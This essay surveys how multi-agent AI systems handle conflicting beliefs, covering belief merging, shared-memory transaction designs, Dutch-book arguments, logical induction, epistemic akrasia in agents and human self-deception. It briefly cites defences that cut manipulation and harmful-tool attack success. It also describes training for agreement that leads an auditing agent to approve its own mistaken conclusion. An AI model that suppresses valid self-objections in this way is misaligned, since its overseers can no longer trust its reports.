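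Belief merging combines the beliefs of several sources without giving the latest one priority. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez set out conditions for it around the turn of the century. The merged beliefs must be consistent and respect any constraints fixed in advance. If the sources are compatible, the result is all their beliefs combined. If two sources conflict, the method must not favour either, so a result compatible with one must also be compatible with the other.

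Konieczny and Pino Pérez studied a family of methods that measure how far each possible world is from each source. The distance is the smallest number of facts that must change to reach a world consistent with the source. The methods then add up each world's distances and keep the worlds with the lowest total.

| World | Security agent | Policy module | Log agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11: patched, restarted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
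| 10: patched, not restarted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 01: not patched, restarted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 00: not patched, not restarted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three worlds tie, so the merged belief excludes only the world in which an unpatched server has restarted, and it includes none of the three original beliefs. This is a fair summary of the evidence, since each tied world requires exactly one part to be wrong, but it is little help to an engineer who has to decide whether to lift the network block. A stricter kind of fairness, which ranks worlds by their largest distance instead of their total, is even less helpful here because all four worlds score 1 and the merged belief excludes nothing.

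Weighting sources by reliability can break the tie. Suppose the security agent's claims are right 95% of the time, the log agent's 90% and the policy module's 80%, with independent errors. If a source is right with probability r, a suitable weight is ln(r / (1 − r)), which gives about 2.9, 2.2 and 1.4. World 10 contradicts only the policy module, so it has the lowest weighted total, 1.4, and the method selects it. In this world, someone patched the server but it never restarted, which is the dangerous case.

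The same figures show how confident to be in that conclusion. If all four worlds were equally likely beforehand, the probability of world 10 is proportional to 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.171. The figures for worlds 11, 00 and 01 are 0.076, 0.036 and 0.004. World 10 therefore has a probability of 0.171 / 0.287, or about 60%. A system that stored only the merged belief would lose the information that the other three worlds have a combined probability of about 40%.

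The weights need a basis, such as a record of how often each source has been right. They also assume that the sources are independent, which is false when one source duplicates another. If a second log agent reads the same log, the unweighted totals become 2 for world 11, 1 for world 10 and 1 for world 00. The system now excludes the world in which the log is wrong, although it has no new evidence about the log.

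### Voting claim by claim

A system could avoid distances and weights by letting its agents vote on each claim. But as in the earlier vote about the server, majorities can accept two claims and reject what follows from them. The simplest case has two claims and their conjunction. Suppose three agents review a software update that should go out only if it has passed its tests (p) and the customer has approved it (q).

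| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The system releases the update if it votes on the reasons but not if it votes on the conclusion, an inconsistency known as the discursive dilemma.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is not specific to majority voting. They considered rules that turn individual judgements on p, q, "p and q" and their denials into group judgements. They asked for a rule with these properties:

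- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
- All individuals count equally, so swapping two people's judgements makes no difference.
- It treats every claim in the same way, so if two claims have the same pattern of support, the group accepts both or neither.
- The group's judgements are complete, consistent, and include whatever follows from them among the claims under vote.

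No rule for two or more agents has all of these properties. For three agents, the table is enough to prove this. Two agents accept p, two accept q, and two accept the denial of "p and q". Because the rule counts all agents equally and treats all claims alike, the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent. If the group rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "p and q", which implies the rejected claim p.

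A system designer therefore has to give something up. One option is to let the system have no verdict on some claims. Another is to stop treating all agents equally, for example by leaving questions about tests to the agent that ran them. A third is to have the agents vote only on the reasons and then calculate the conclusion from those votes, but the group may then accept a conclusion that most of its members reject.

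Distance-based merging avoids inconsistency by choosing among whole worlds instead of deciding each claim separately. If it counts only p and q as facts, the world where both are true has a total distance of 2 from the three agents, and every other world has 3 or 4, so the update goes out. But if it also counts "p and q" as a fact that can differ, that world's total rises to 4, and it ties with the world where only p is true and the world where only q is true. The outcome therefore depends on whether "p and q" is counted separately, which has nothing to do with the update itself.

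### Last write wins

Developers of agent systems mostly settle conflicts with rules for shared memory. The simplest rule is "last write wins", which means that when two agents store different values for the same item, the memory keeps the later one. Every agent that reads the item afterwards gets the same value.

The last-write-wins rule does not establish whether the latest value is true, and it can discard good work without anyone noticing. In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to one shared item at the same time, and the memory silently lost work in all 20 trials. In a larger experiment, last write wins kept only 10 of every 40 contributions.

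### Transactional commits

Databases deal with this problem by checking a write before accepting it. Khan's system, S-Bus, records which version of each item an agent has read. If any of them has changed before the agent saves its work, S-Bus rejects the write, and the agent has to read the new version and try again. In Khan's example, two agents write database code and tests from a description of a PostgreSQL database, while a third agent changes the description to SQLite. With last write wins, the code and tests would be saved even though they were written for the wrong database, whereas S-Bus makes both agents redo their work.

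S-Bus guarantees that no agent saves work based on an outdated version of something it recorded the agent reading. In tests that produced 427,308 refused writes, Khan found no lost updates. In a planning task, 590 of 639 saved pieces of work were based on diverging versions without the check, compared with none of 638 with it. However, in Khan's main multi-agent test, S-Bus could detect only about 26% of what agents used within a single step, because they also used information already in their context windows.

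S-Bus also checks only versions, not meaning. When several agents wrote to a single shared document, it kept every agent's contribution, including those that contradicted each other. As a result, the document contradicted itself in every trial with S-Bus, compared with 85.6% of trials with last write wins.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares the contents of claims. An agent first stores a claim as a draft. Before committing it, MemTX checks that the claim has enough evidence and has not expired, then looks for a committed claim that gives a different value for the same property of the same thing. If such a claim appeared after the agent began its transaction, MemTX rejects the agent's claim as stale. Otherwise, it keeps the claim from the source with more authority. If two different sources have equal authority, it sets the new claim aside for a person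 to review.

MemTX also records which claims each belief came from. If a lookup tool wrongly reports that an order qualifies for a refund, and someone later withdraws the report, MemTX withdraws the beliefs derived from it, sets aside summaries that used it, and lists any refund it cannot undo. An automated check of 5.5 million possible system states found no violations of MemTX's rules for repairs or for blocking irreversible actions.

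The researchers tested MemTX with five language models on 90 invented cases, 60 of which contained traps. With four of the models, MemTX succeeded in 81% to 96% of cases, more than any of eight alternatives. With GPT-5.5, it succeeded in 75.6%, and an alternative to which the researchers had added one of MemTX's features succeeded in 77.8%, too small a difference to show which is better. On 56 harder cases, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 92.9% with MemTX and 76.8% with that alternative.

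Two failures are more informative than the averages. In some of the harder cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary without recording where it came from. Every method failed all of these cases with every model, because a system can't trace an undeclared source. In other cases, MemTX correctly rejected a stale claim, but the agent tried again. The new transaction began after the rival claim had appeared, so MemTX no longer treated the old claim as late and decided by authority instead, which meant an outdated claim from a senior source could win.

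### Keeping both claims

*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) keeps conflicting claims in memory, together with their sources and evidence. It combines two memories by taking every entry from both, so copies that have received the same entries always end up in the same state, whatever order the entries arrived in. When an agent needs an answer, a separate program may choose one of the claims or none, but it cannot change the memory.

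Volkov and colleagues tested this on 282 questions with conflicting facts from an existing benchmark. They also ran 50 simulated tasks in which every system had the same opportunity to check facts before acting.

| What the memory does with a conflict | Questions right | Questions wrong | No answer | Simulated tasks successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the latest claim | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 60% |
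| Keeps both and readily picks one | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 80% |
| Keeps both and declines close conflicts | 64.9% | 2.1% | 33.0% | 100% |

On the benchmark questions, caution lost about 92 right answers for every wrong one it avoided, because the latest fact was usually correct. In the simulated tasks, keeping only the latest claim led to confident mistakes in 40% of cases, and caution removed them. A plain log of all the claims did as well as StateFuse when it used the same cautious rule. StateFuse's advantage is that it flags the conflict, while readers of the log have to find it themselves.

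StateFuse also lets an agent withdraw a claim by its content, without knowing the identifier of the original entry. In 13 test cases, this corrected every error, while withdrawal by identifier corrected 10. The withdrawal also suppresses identical claims that arrive later, which stops an old mistake from coming back but could also suppress a claim that has since become true. If someone withdraws "the server is offline" on Monday and the server goes offline on Friday, the claims need dates for the memory to tell them apart.

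Keeping both claims postpones the decision about which is true, and it helps only when the memory detects the conflict. Like MemTX, StateFuse checks for different values of the same property of the same thing, so neither system would detect the conflict about the patched server by itself.

### Explicit belief records

The remaining design is meant to record why an agent believes something. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a system in which each belief has a strength, a degree of uncertainty, a list of evidence, a score for the reliability of its source, and a score for how easily manipulation could change it. A filter blocks large changes that have little supporting evidence. Agreement among agents counts for less if they share a source or seem to be coordinating, which addresses the problem of copied votes.

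These records should let an engineer trace a changed belief back to the evidence and source behind it. The scores can still be wrong, because a language model proposes the changes to the records and can misread the evidence.

The tests mostly covered manipulation. In 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text, a prototype reduced the share of unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 cases where attackers tried to make an agent use a harmful tool, their success rate fell from 6.5% to zero. Neither test included honest agents whose beliefs were well supported but could not all be true. In the patched-server example, the filter might find nothing to block, since each belief has a respectable source and nobody is trying to mislead anyone.

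### Agreement on a record and agreement with the facts

All of these methods can leave a system with one consistent record that is false. If the security agent has the most authority and is wrong, every part may believe that the server is patched. Even common knowledge, as the philosopher David Lewis defined it, need not be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* quotes him regretting the name for that reason.

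A record can also be accurate but omit something important. Yu and colleagues examined 398 pairs of runs in which one run had met a requirement and the other had violated it. When they removed one type of evidence from the logs, such as whether an agent had received a message or whether a repair had lasted, 328 of the pairs became indistinguishable. In one pair, both shortened logs showed the same repair to a server's encryption settings, so no reasoning from them could establish in which run somebody had later undone it.

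New evidence can resolve conflicts that a rule for combining existing claims cannot. In the server example, an engineer can check whether the patch is installed and when the server last started. The answers would show which part was wrong. The engineer might also find that the server restarted without the patch. Merging had ruled out that possibility because it requires two mistakes instead of one, but two agents can be wrong at the same time.

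## Whether a system should always be made consistent

An engineer can settle the conflict about the patched server by logging in and checking, but a large system may contain thousands of disagreements, and nobody has time to check them all. A well-known argument for resolving them anyway is that someone who knows nothing about the facts could take money from a system whose credences conflict.

### The sure loss

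Suppose one part of a trading system has a credence of 0.4 in a claim p, and another part has a credence of 0.6. Each will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if p is true, at a price equal to its credence. An outsider buys a ticket from the first part for $0.40 and sells it to the second for $0.60.

| | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| The part at 0.4 sells a ticket | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| The part at 0.6 buys a ticket | +$0.40 | −$0.60 |
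| Whole system | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, anyone who uses their credences as betting prices is vulnerable to a Dutch book if those credences break the laws of probability. If the credences obey the basic laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

The argument also covers conflicts that appear only when three or more parts are considered together, such as the three credences of 0.9 in the server example. An outsider can sell those parts one ticket each for a total of $2.70, but the tickets return at most $2. Any two tickets would cost $1.80 and might return $2, so the loss is certain only when the system holds all three.

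### What the argument assumes

The trading example works only under three conditions:

- Both parts trade for one owner.
- Both prices are open to the same outsider.
- Nobody checks the total before the trades go through.

*How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley, 2024) explains David Christensen's 1991 point that a bookie can make a Dutch book against any two people with different credences. Each expects to win a bet against the other, so both will pay the bookie a small fee to arrange it. The pair is certain to lose the fees, but neither person is certain to lose money individually, and the pair's loss does not show that either is irrational. The loss matters much more to a company that owns both parts of a system, because it bears the combined loss.

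It matters that the outsider sees both prices, because the same prices can also guarantee the system a gain. If the part at 0.4 buys a ticket and the part at 0.6 sells one, the system makes 20 cents whatever happens. An outsider who sees both prices will instead buy from the part at 0.4 and sell to the part at 0.6, so the system loses money. Outsiders who each see only one price might trade in either direction, although the system would still lose 20 cents if two of them happened to make those same two trades.

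Checking the total is often the easiest way to prevent the loss. A program that sees both orders before they are final could refuse one, or have the two parts trade with each other at $0.50. The money would then stay inside the system, and neither part would have to change its credence. For the three server tickets, the program would need the kind of joint test that finds conflicts among three claims.

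The argument also assumes that a part will trade at its credence. *Bets on Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2011) shows why a part with a shared budget might refuse. Three people share one pot of money and want to increase it. In the dark, each puts on a black or white hat, chosen by a fair coin toss. They all have a credence of 3/4 in the claim that the hats are not all the same colour, because it is true in six of the eight possible combinations. A bookie sells one of them a $3 ticket that pays $4 if the claim is true.

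When the lights come on, each person sees the other two hats but not their own. Anyone who sees two different colours is certain of the claim. Anyone who sees two matching hats gives it a probability of 1/2, and there is always at least one such person. The bookie offers to buy the ticket back for $2, a price that person should consider fair. If someone accepts, the group has lost $1 whatever colours the hats are, even though nobody has misread the evidence.

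But suppose Alice sees two matching hats and expects anyone else who does to sell. If the hats are not all the same colour, she is the only one who would sell, and selling would cost the group $2. If they are all the same colour, the others will sell without her. If she refuses, the group's expected gain on the second bet therefore rises from zero to $1. So she can have a credence of 1/2 and still refuse a bet at that price, which means the bookie cannot count on finding a seller.

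A difference between credences may also just mean that one part knows more. Bradley considers a person who on Sunday has a credence of 0.5 that Monday will be cloudy, and on Monday, after seeing the sky, has a credence of 0.9. A bet that looks fair on Sunday and another that looks fair on Monday can together guarantee a loss. But if the person had known on Sunday which odds would seem fair on Monday, they would have deferred to their better-informed later self and declined the first bet. Bradley argues that someone who knows about all the bets throughout can accept a set that guarantees a loss only if neither self defers to the other. By the same reasoning, a gap between two parts is more worrying if it persists after each has learned which odds the other considers fair.

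### How much a bookie could win from language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the profit that an imaginary bookie could guarantee by betting against 15 models. Each model saw 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and gave the probabilities of 14 related events on the next day, answering each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise and 0.8167 to "one or the other". The last figure should have been 0.7833, the sum of the first two. A bookie who bought a third of a ticket on each of the separate events and sold a third of a ticket on the combination would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

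The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% of the stake for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

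When Andrews and Sarkar named the company and added a news headline about it, GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent. The model may have interpreted the headline differently in each session. A developer who judged the model only by its coherence would therefore have a reason to leave out the news. A better test would also measure whether the headline improved the forecasts.

Some inconsistencies are small enough to ignore. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) counts a set of forecasts as inconsistent only if a bookie's guaranteed profit from them is at least 0.01 in a market with a $1 subsidy.

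### Coherence for a reasoner with limited time

No real system could be fully coherent about everything, because it would have to be certain of every logical truth, as in the case of Watson and the bomb. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a credence of 10%, but full coherence allows only 0 or 1.

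The bookie also has limits, so a system can have prices that guarantee a loss without anyone being able to find the bets. A comment on the LessWrong post *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* describes n tickets that cost $1 each. Each pays n + 1 dollars if three simple claims, or their denials, are all true. If at least one ticket must win, a buyer who takes them all is certain to profit. Otherwise the buyer could lose everything. Finding out which is the case is, in general, as hard as the problem that solvers face when they check a large set of claims for consistency.

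Garrabrant and colleagues replace full coherence with a standard that takes these limits into account. They imagine a market in which a share of any mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true:

1. Each day, the reasoner publishes its credences as prices.
2. Traders place orders after seeing the prices. Their computing time can grow from day to day, but no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
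3. A slow process proves theorems, which rule out some of the ways the sentences could be true or false.
4. A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings has no upper limit over time but never falls below some fixed level.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. A reasoner that priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would not qualify, because a trader could buy one share a day, risk a limited amount until the theorem was proved, and then make 50 cents a day without end.

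The standard does allow some certain losses. One trader in the paper compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, "it is not the case that it is not the case that...", which is true in exactly the same circumstances. When the prices differ by d dollars, the trader buys d shares of the cheaper sentence and sells d shares of the other, for a certain profit of d². With a gap of 20 cents, the profit is 4 cents. If the gap never closes, the trader makes 4 cents every day and exploits the market. But if the gap halves each day, the total profit is

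0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + … ≈ $0.053.

This trader wins a few cents for certain, but the total stays limited, so it does not exploit the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard. Each day, the program combines the traders into one large trader and searches for prices at which it has no reason to trade. Such prices exist only because the traders must adjust their orders gradually. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they would buy or sell at every price. If they switch gradually, they do neither at some price in between.

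The program's credences become fully coherent in the limit, and it learns many logical patterns long before it can prove the individual cases. For example, before anyone has run a computation, it can learn that the output cannot be both 0 and 1, and keep its credences in the two outputs from adding up to much more than 1. But Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently, has poor guarantees about how soon it will improve, and does not choose what to reason about.

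Their theory concerns one reasoner's credences about mathematics, so it applies to a system of parts only by analogy. It still suggests treating a conflict that soon disappears differently from one that keeps causing losses. Two parts that use different price lists every day deserve much more of an engineer's time than two parts that disagree about a price for a minute while a database updates.

### Disagreement that reveals errors

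Even a lasting disagreement can be useful. Suppose two detectors answer the same yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 items. Each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Result | Calculation | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.9 × 0.9 | 810 |
| One right and one wrong | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 180 |
| Both wrong | 0.1 × 0.1 | 10 |

If someone reliably checks all 180 cases where the two detectors disagree, only 10 errors remain undetected, or 1% of all cases. If developers instead train one detector to copy the other, the disagreements disappear and 100 errors remain, or 10%. Egan argued that separate fragments can stop a false belief from spreading. Keeping the detectors separate also helps people find mistakes, because they can check the cases where the detectors disagree.

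Making 180 checks leaves 90 fewer errors than using one detector alone, so the checks are worthwhile if missing an error is more than twice as bad as making a check. After the copying, 180 checks of randomly chosen items would find only about 18 errors.

The benefit shrinks if the detectors make the same errors, as agents that copy from one database do. If each still gets 10% of items wrong, including 8% that both get wrong, they disagree on only 4% of items, and checking all of those leaves the shared 8% undetected.

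### A conclusion that its own author rejects

The detectors answer the same question, but a part of an AI agent may instead judge whether the agent's reasoning was good. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that correctly concludes from a program's source code that one function has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but it does not find a specific error. The agent's self-assessment, which judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent keeps its conclusion.

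Philosophers call this condition epistemic akrasia, which means believing something while also believing that the belief is unjustified. It is not a hidden inconsistency as defined earlier, because the function can have a flaw even if the agent has no good reason to think so. Developers might still want to remove the conflict. They could make the agent withdraw any conclusion it assesses as unjustified, or reward it in training whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree.

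Philosophers disagree about which attitude, if either, the agent should drop. On defeat views, the warning removes the justification the source code provided, so the agent should drop its conclusion. Otherwise it could dismiss any warning by reasoning that its conclusion is true and the warning must therefore be misleading. Michael Titelbaum's right-reason view implies that, because the agent reasoned well in this case, it should instead drop the judgment that it did not. Level-splitting views allow it to keep both, because the code can support the conclusion while the warning supports the doubt.

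Agolli thinks the best defence of the veto avoids this dispute. If an agent cannot tell accurate warnings from misleading ones, it can only obey them all or ignore them all. When most warnings are accurate, it does better to obey. Agolli's reply can be set out in steps:

1. An agent may keep a conclusion that its self-assessment rejects.
2. The process that keeps or drops conclusions may use information about the quality of the reasoning that the self-assessment lacks.
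3. If that information is good enough, the agent does better by keeping some rejected conclusions than by dropping them all.
4. In other agents, the self-assessment has found a real mistake, and the conclusion should go.
5. The conflict alone does not show which kind of agent it is.
6. So neither automatic withdrawal nor a reward for agreement is right in general.

### A thousand warnings

Agolli supports the third step with an invented example in which 1,000 conclusions have each received a warning. The reasoning is sound in 100 cases and defective in 900. The agent gains a point for keeping a sound conclusion, loses a point for keeping a defective one and scores nothing for dropping either. Dropping all the conclusions scores 0, and keeping them all scores −800.

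Suppose the agent has an internal signal, such as a level of confidence, that is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the defective ones. If the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50. The self-assessment cannot use this signal, but it has a separate check.

| Signal | Self-assessment's check | Sound | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Favourable | 38 | 1 |
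| Present | Unfavourable | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Favourable | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unfavourable | 3 | 836 |

The self-assessment approves a conclusion when its check is favourable and rejects it otherwise. It is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But giving it a veto would change the outcome only in the 101 cases where the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and it is wrong in 57 of those. The veto would lower the agent's score from 50 to 37.

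The rejections are still informative. Of the conclusions the agent keeps, 44 of the 101 rejected ones are defective, compared with one of the 39 approved ones. Suppose the agent also reports its conclusions, with the same scoring, and can verify any of them first, with 0.2 points deducted for each verification. Verifying the rejected group would raise its reporting score from 13 to 36.8, while verifying the approved group would lower its score from 37 to 30.2. The agent does best if it keeps the rejected conclusions for its own reasoning but verifies them before reporting them.

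This result is sensitive to the penalty for mistakes. If keeping a defective conclusion loses w points instead of one, keeping the 101 disputed conclusions scores 57 − 44w, which is negative when w is above about 1.3. A modest increase in the penalty would therefore make the veto better than keeping these conclusions unchecked. Agolli acknowledges that the example depends on its scoring and on the invented figures.

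### Why a reward for agreement can fail

An agent can also earn a reward for agreement by learning to approve whatever it has concluded. Agolli gives the example of an auditing agent that decides an invoice was paid twice because two ledger entries share an identifier, although identifiers in that ledger are not unique. When the agent assesses its conclusion, it correctly objects, but training for agreement could remove the objection without correcting the mistake.

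Agolli also compares two groups of agents with the same number of conflicts. Each group keeps 140 of 1,000 conclusions, and the self-assessment rejects all 1,000. In one group, 95 of the kept conclusions are sound, so a veto would lower its score from 50 to 0. In the other, only 45 are sound, so a veto would raise its score from −50 to 0. No rule based only on the conflicts could give the right result for both groups.

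Agolli therefore proposes that a rejection should lead to scrutiny, and to automatic withdrawal only if there is evidence that withdrawal improves the agent's choices among the conclusions it would otherwise keep. Developers should also give the self-assessment access to the signal, or to a record of how well the agent's choices have turned out, while keeping its own checks in place. This information would resolve the conflict in the example, because the self-assessment would then support keeping the 101 disputed conclusions.

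The second step of the argument has the least evidence. In one study that Agolli cites, a probe detected a model's wrong answers with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for the model's own judgment and 0.5 for guessing. In another, a model's confidence predicted whether it would abandon an answer after contrary advice. But both studies were about correct answers, which can come from bad reasoning. No study has yet shown that a model has a signal of sound reasoning that guides what it keeps after a credible warning but that it can't use when assessing itself. The argument shows that a veto could make an agent worse, but not whether it would do so in any existing agent.

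### One agent or two

One objection is that the conclusion and the self-assessment may not belong to a single agent. A language model might answer one prompt by saying that a function has a flaw, and another by saying that its analysis does not justify that conclusion. Agolli agrees that this would not be enough for akrasia. The agent would have to use the conclusion as a premise in later reasoning and action, and the self-assessment would have to affect what the agent reports and when it asks for verification.

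Agolli suggests testing for two separate attitudes by changing their causes one at a time. Changing the internal signal should affect which conclusions the agent keeps but not its self-assessment. Changing the evaluator's record should affect the self-assessment but, when the signal is strong, not which conclusions the agent keeps. These results would be good evidence of two states with separate causes, but they would not show that both states belong to one agent, because a worker and an independent reviewer could pass the same test.

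Agolli replies that the advice to developers does not depend on the answer. A reviewer with a veto over a separate worker can also be reliable overall but wrong in most cases where it overrules the worker. If there are two agents, the philosophical debate about akrasia no longer applies directly, but developers still have to decide how much authority to give the reviewer.

### When to repair, tolerate or investigate

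Some conflicts aren't worth resolving. Johnston gives the example of someone who picks up inconsistent beliefs about welding from a lecture and will never think about welding again. Other conflicts need an answer by a deadline, which in an AI system is usually the next action that depends on the disputed claim. The right response then depends heavily on whether that action is reversible.

Consider the network block on the server. The reliability figures used earlier to merge the three parts' beliefs give a probability of about 26% that the server is both patched and restarted. Suppose that lifting the block is worth $100 if the server is safe, and that a reliable check costs $5. The expected values are then:

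| Choice | If a mistake costs $10,000 | If a mistake costs $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the block now | −$7,374 | $22.30 |
| Check, and lift it only if the server is safe | $21 | $21 |
| Leave the block in place | $0 | $0 |

An intrusion can do irreversible damage, so the system should check before lifting the block. If a mistake would cost only the few dollars needed to restore the block, the system could lift it at once and tolerate the conflict. If a mistake would be expensive and the check cost $50, the best choice would be to leave the block in place. The system can make any of these choices while its parts still disagree.

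A common decision is more urgent when parts of a system share resources. Two parts that spend the same budget or control the same machine can keep different credences, but something has to coordinate what they do, such as the program that compares trades before they go through. Without such a program, developers have a stronger reason to make the parts' credences agree.

The right response to a disagreement also depends on its source. If one part has missed a correction that another has received, there is little to learn from the conflict, and the system should update the outdated belief. If both parts have good but different evidence, copying one belief over the other would lose information. If the answer could change what the system does, the parts should share their evidence or someone should investigate.

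A system benefits from independent errors only if it responds to the disagreements they produce. If it always follows the same detector and nobody checks the items on which the two detectors differ, it will still be wrong 10% of the time.

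## Self-deception in people

*Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) describes a businesswoman whose mistaken belief comforts her, whereas David Lewis had nothing to gain from believing that Nassau Street ran east-west. Her balance sheets and her customers' complaints show that her business is failing, and she is intelligent enough to understand them. But she wants it to succeed and would be ashamed if it failed, so she concludes that it will soon make a profit and takes out a loan. Most people would say that she is deceiving herself, but it is hard to explain how anyone could do that.

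### Two paradoxes

In an ordinary deception, one person believes that a claim p is false and intentionally gets another person to believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) explains that two paradoxes follow if the deceiver and the victim are the same person:

- **The static paradox.** As the deceiver, the person believes not-p. As the victim, the person believes p. So the person believes both at once.
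- **The dynamic paradox.** A deceiver knows the plan, and a plan to deceive fails if the victim knows about it. So the person must both know and not know what they are doing.

The static paradox remains a problem even though someone can believe p and believe not-p without ever believing "p and not-p". Three of Lewis's beliefs conflicted only in combination, whereas a self-deceiver supposedly believes a claim and its plain denial. On the traditional view, the painful belief that not-p also drives the person to believe p, so one belief must cause the other without the person ever comparing them.

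People can avoid both paradoxes by deceiving their future selves. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, imagines Ike, a forgetful prankster who writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day. He knows this is false, but he believes it when he reads the entry weeks later. Ike never holds both beliefs at once, and he has forgotten the plan by the time it works. The businesswoman, however, deceives herself while she is still receiving the bad news.

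In experiments, people treated an intention, a motive or a change of belief as sufficient for self-deception, but none of them as necessary (Isern-Mas and Hannikainen 2025, in *Self-Deception*). Everyday usage therefore does not show which part of the traditional view to give up.

Philosophers have given three main answers, which differ in how they explain Mele's example of a student named Sid. Sid is very fond of his classmate Roz, but she refuses to date him and reminds him that she has a steady boyfriend. Sid decides that she is playing hard to get to make him prove his love, and takes her refusals as evidence that she loves him.

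### Davidson's divided mind

Donald Davidson held that self-deception is intentional and involves contradictory beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he thought that a self-deceiver's mind is not fully integrated, so it can hold two contradictory beliefs as long as something keeps them apart. He compared such a mind to a brain with a "perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy", but firmly denied that the division creates separate agents.

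On this account, Sid believes that Roz does not love him. The belief hurts, so he sets out to make himself believe the opposite by reinterpreting what she says. He has a hidden inconsistency like Lewis's, but Sid has a motive for keeping his beliefs separate.

Krstić objects in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025) that if one part of a mind deceives another, the self does not deceive itself. The deceiving part would also need remarkable abilities. Van Leeuwen points out that it would have to aim at deception, believe the truth, pass information to the rest of the mind, and know what the rest of the mind already knew. The philosopher Mark Johnston complained that this makes a self-deceiver look like someone with multiple personalities.

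Davidson could reply that his divisions are only boundaries between beliefs, but something still has to pick out the threatening evidence and reinterpret it. If Sid does this knowingly, the dynamic paradox returns, and if a part of him does it, that part starts to look like an agent. Davidson's division therefore answers the static paradox better than the dynamic one.

### Mele's biased thinking

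Mele rejects both the second belief and the intention. He argues that "deceive" can simply mean causing someone to believe something false. He once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing that they were, and in this sense he deceived his son without intending to. He offers four conditions that are together enough for someone to deceive themselves into believing p:

1. The belief that p is false.
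2. The person treats evidence about p in a biased way because of a motive.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way.
4. The evidence the person has supports not-p more strongly than p.

Sid meets all four. He wants Roz to love him, and this leads him to treat her refusals as evidence that she does, when they suggest the opposite. He can do this without ever having believed that she doesn't love him, so he needs no second belief to hide. He also needs no plan, because his desire can direct his attention and change how he interprets things without his noticing.

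Mele supports this with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. She had 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease whose advanced stages were associated with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, and less convinced than the men. When the article described only modest risks, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared. The women who felt threatened may have read the article more critically or less carefully, but in either case they need not have believed it first and then persuaded themselves not to.

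A desire doesn't always bias belief, and Mele's later work explains the difference by the cost of each possible error. For parents whose son stands accused of treason, wrongly believing him guilty would be terrible. For the agents who work with him, wrongly believing him innocent could be dangerous. As a simple model, suppose someone accepts a claim whenever this has a lower expected cost than rejecting it. They will then accept p when

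P(p) > A / (A + R),

where A is the cost of wrongly accepting p and R is the cost of wrongly rejecting it. If the parents think R is nine times A, they will accept their son's innocence at any probability above 10%. If his colleagues think A is nine times R, they will require more than 90%.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that people do not always deceive themselves when a motive lowers their standard of evidence, so self-deception must require something else, which he thinks is an intention. Mele replies that the intention needs explaining too. Whatever leads a person to form it on one occasion and not another might itself explain why their belief is biased only on the first.

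Another objection is that self-deceivers often behave as if they knew the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who believes she does not have cancer but writes a detailed will and unusually affectionate letters that suggest she is about to leave. Mele answers that she may think only that there is a significant chance she is ill. If her credence that she has cancer is 0.3, she can believe she is probably well and still have good reason to write a will, so one consistent credence explains both what she says and what she does.

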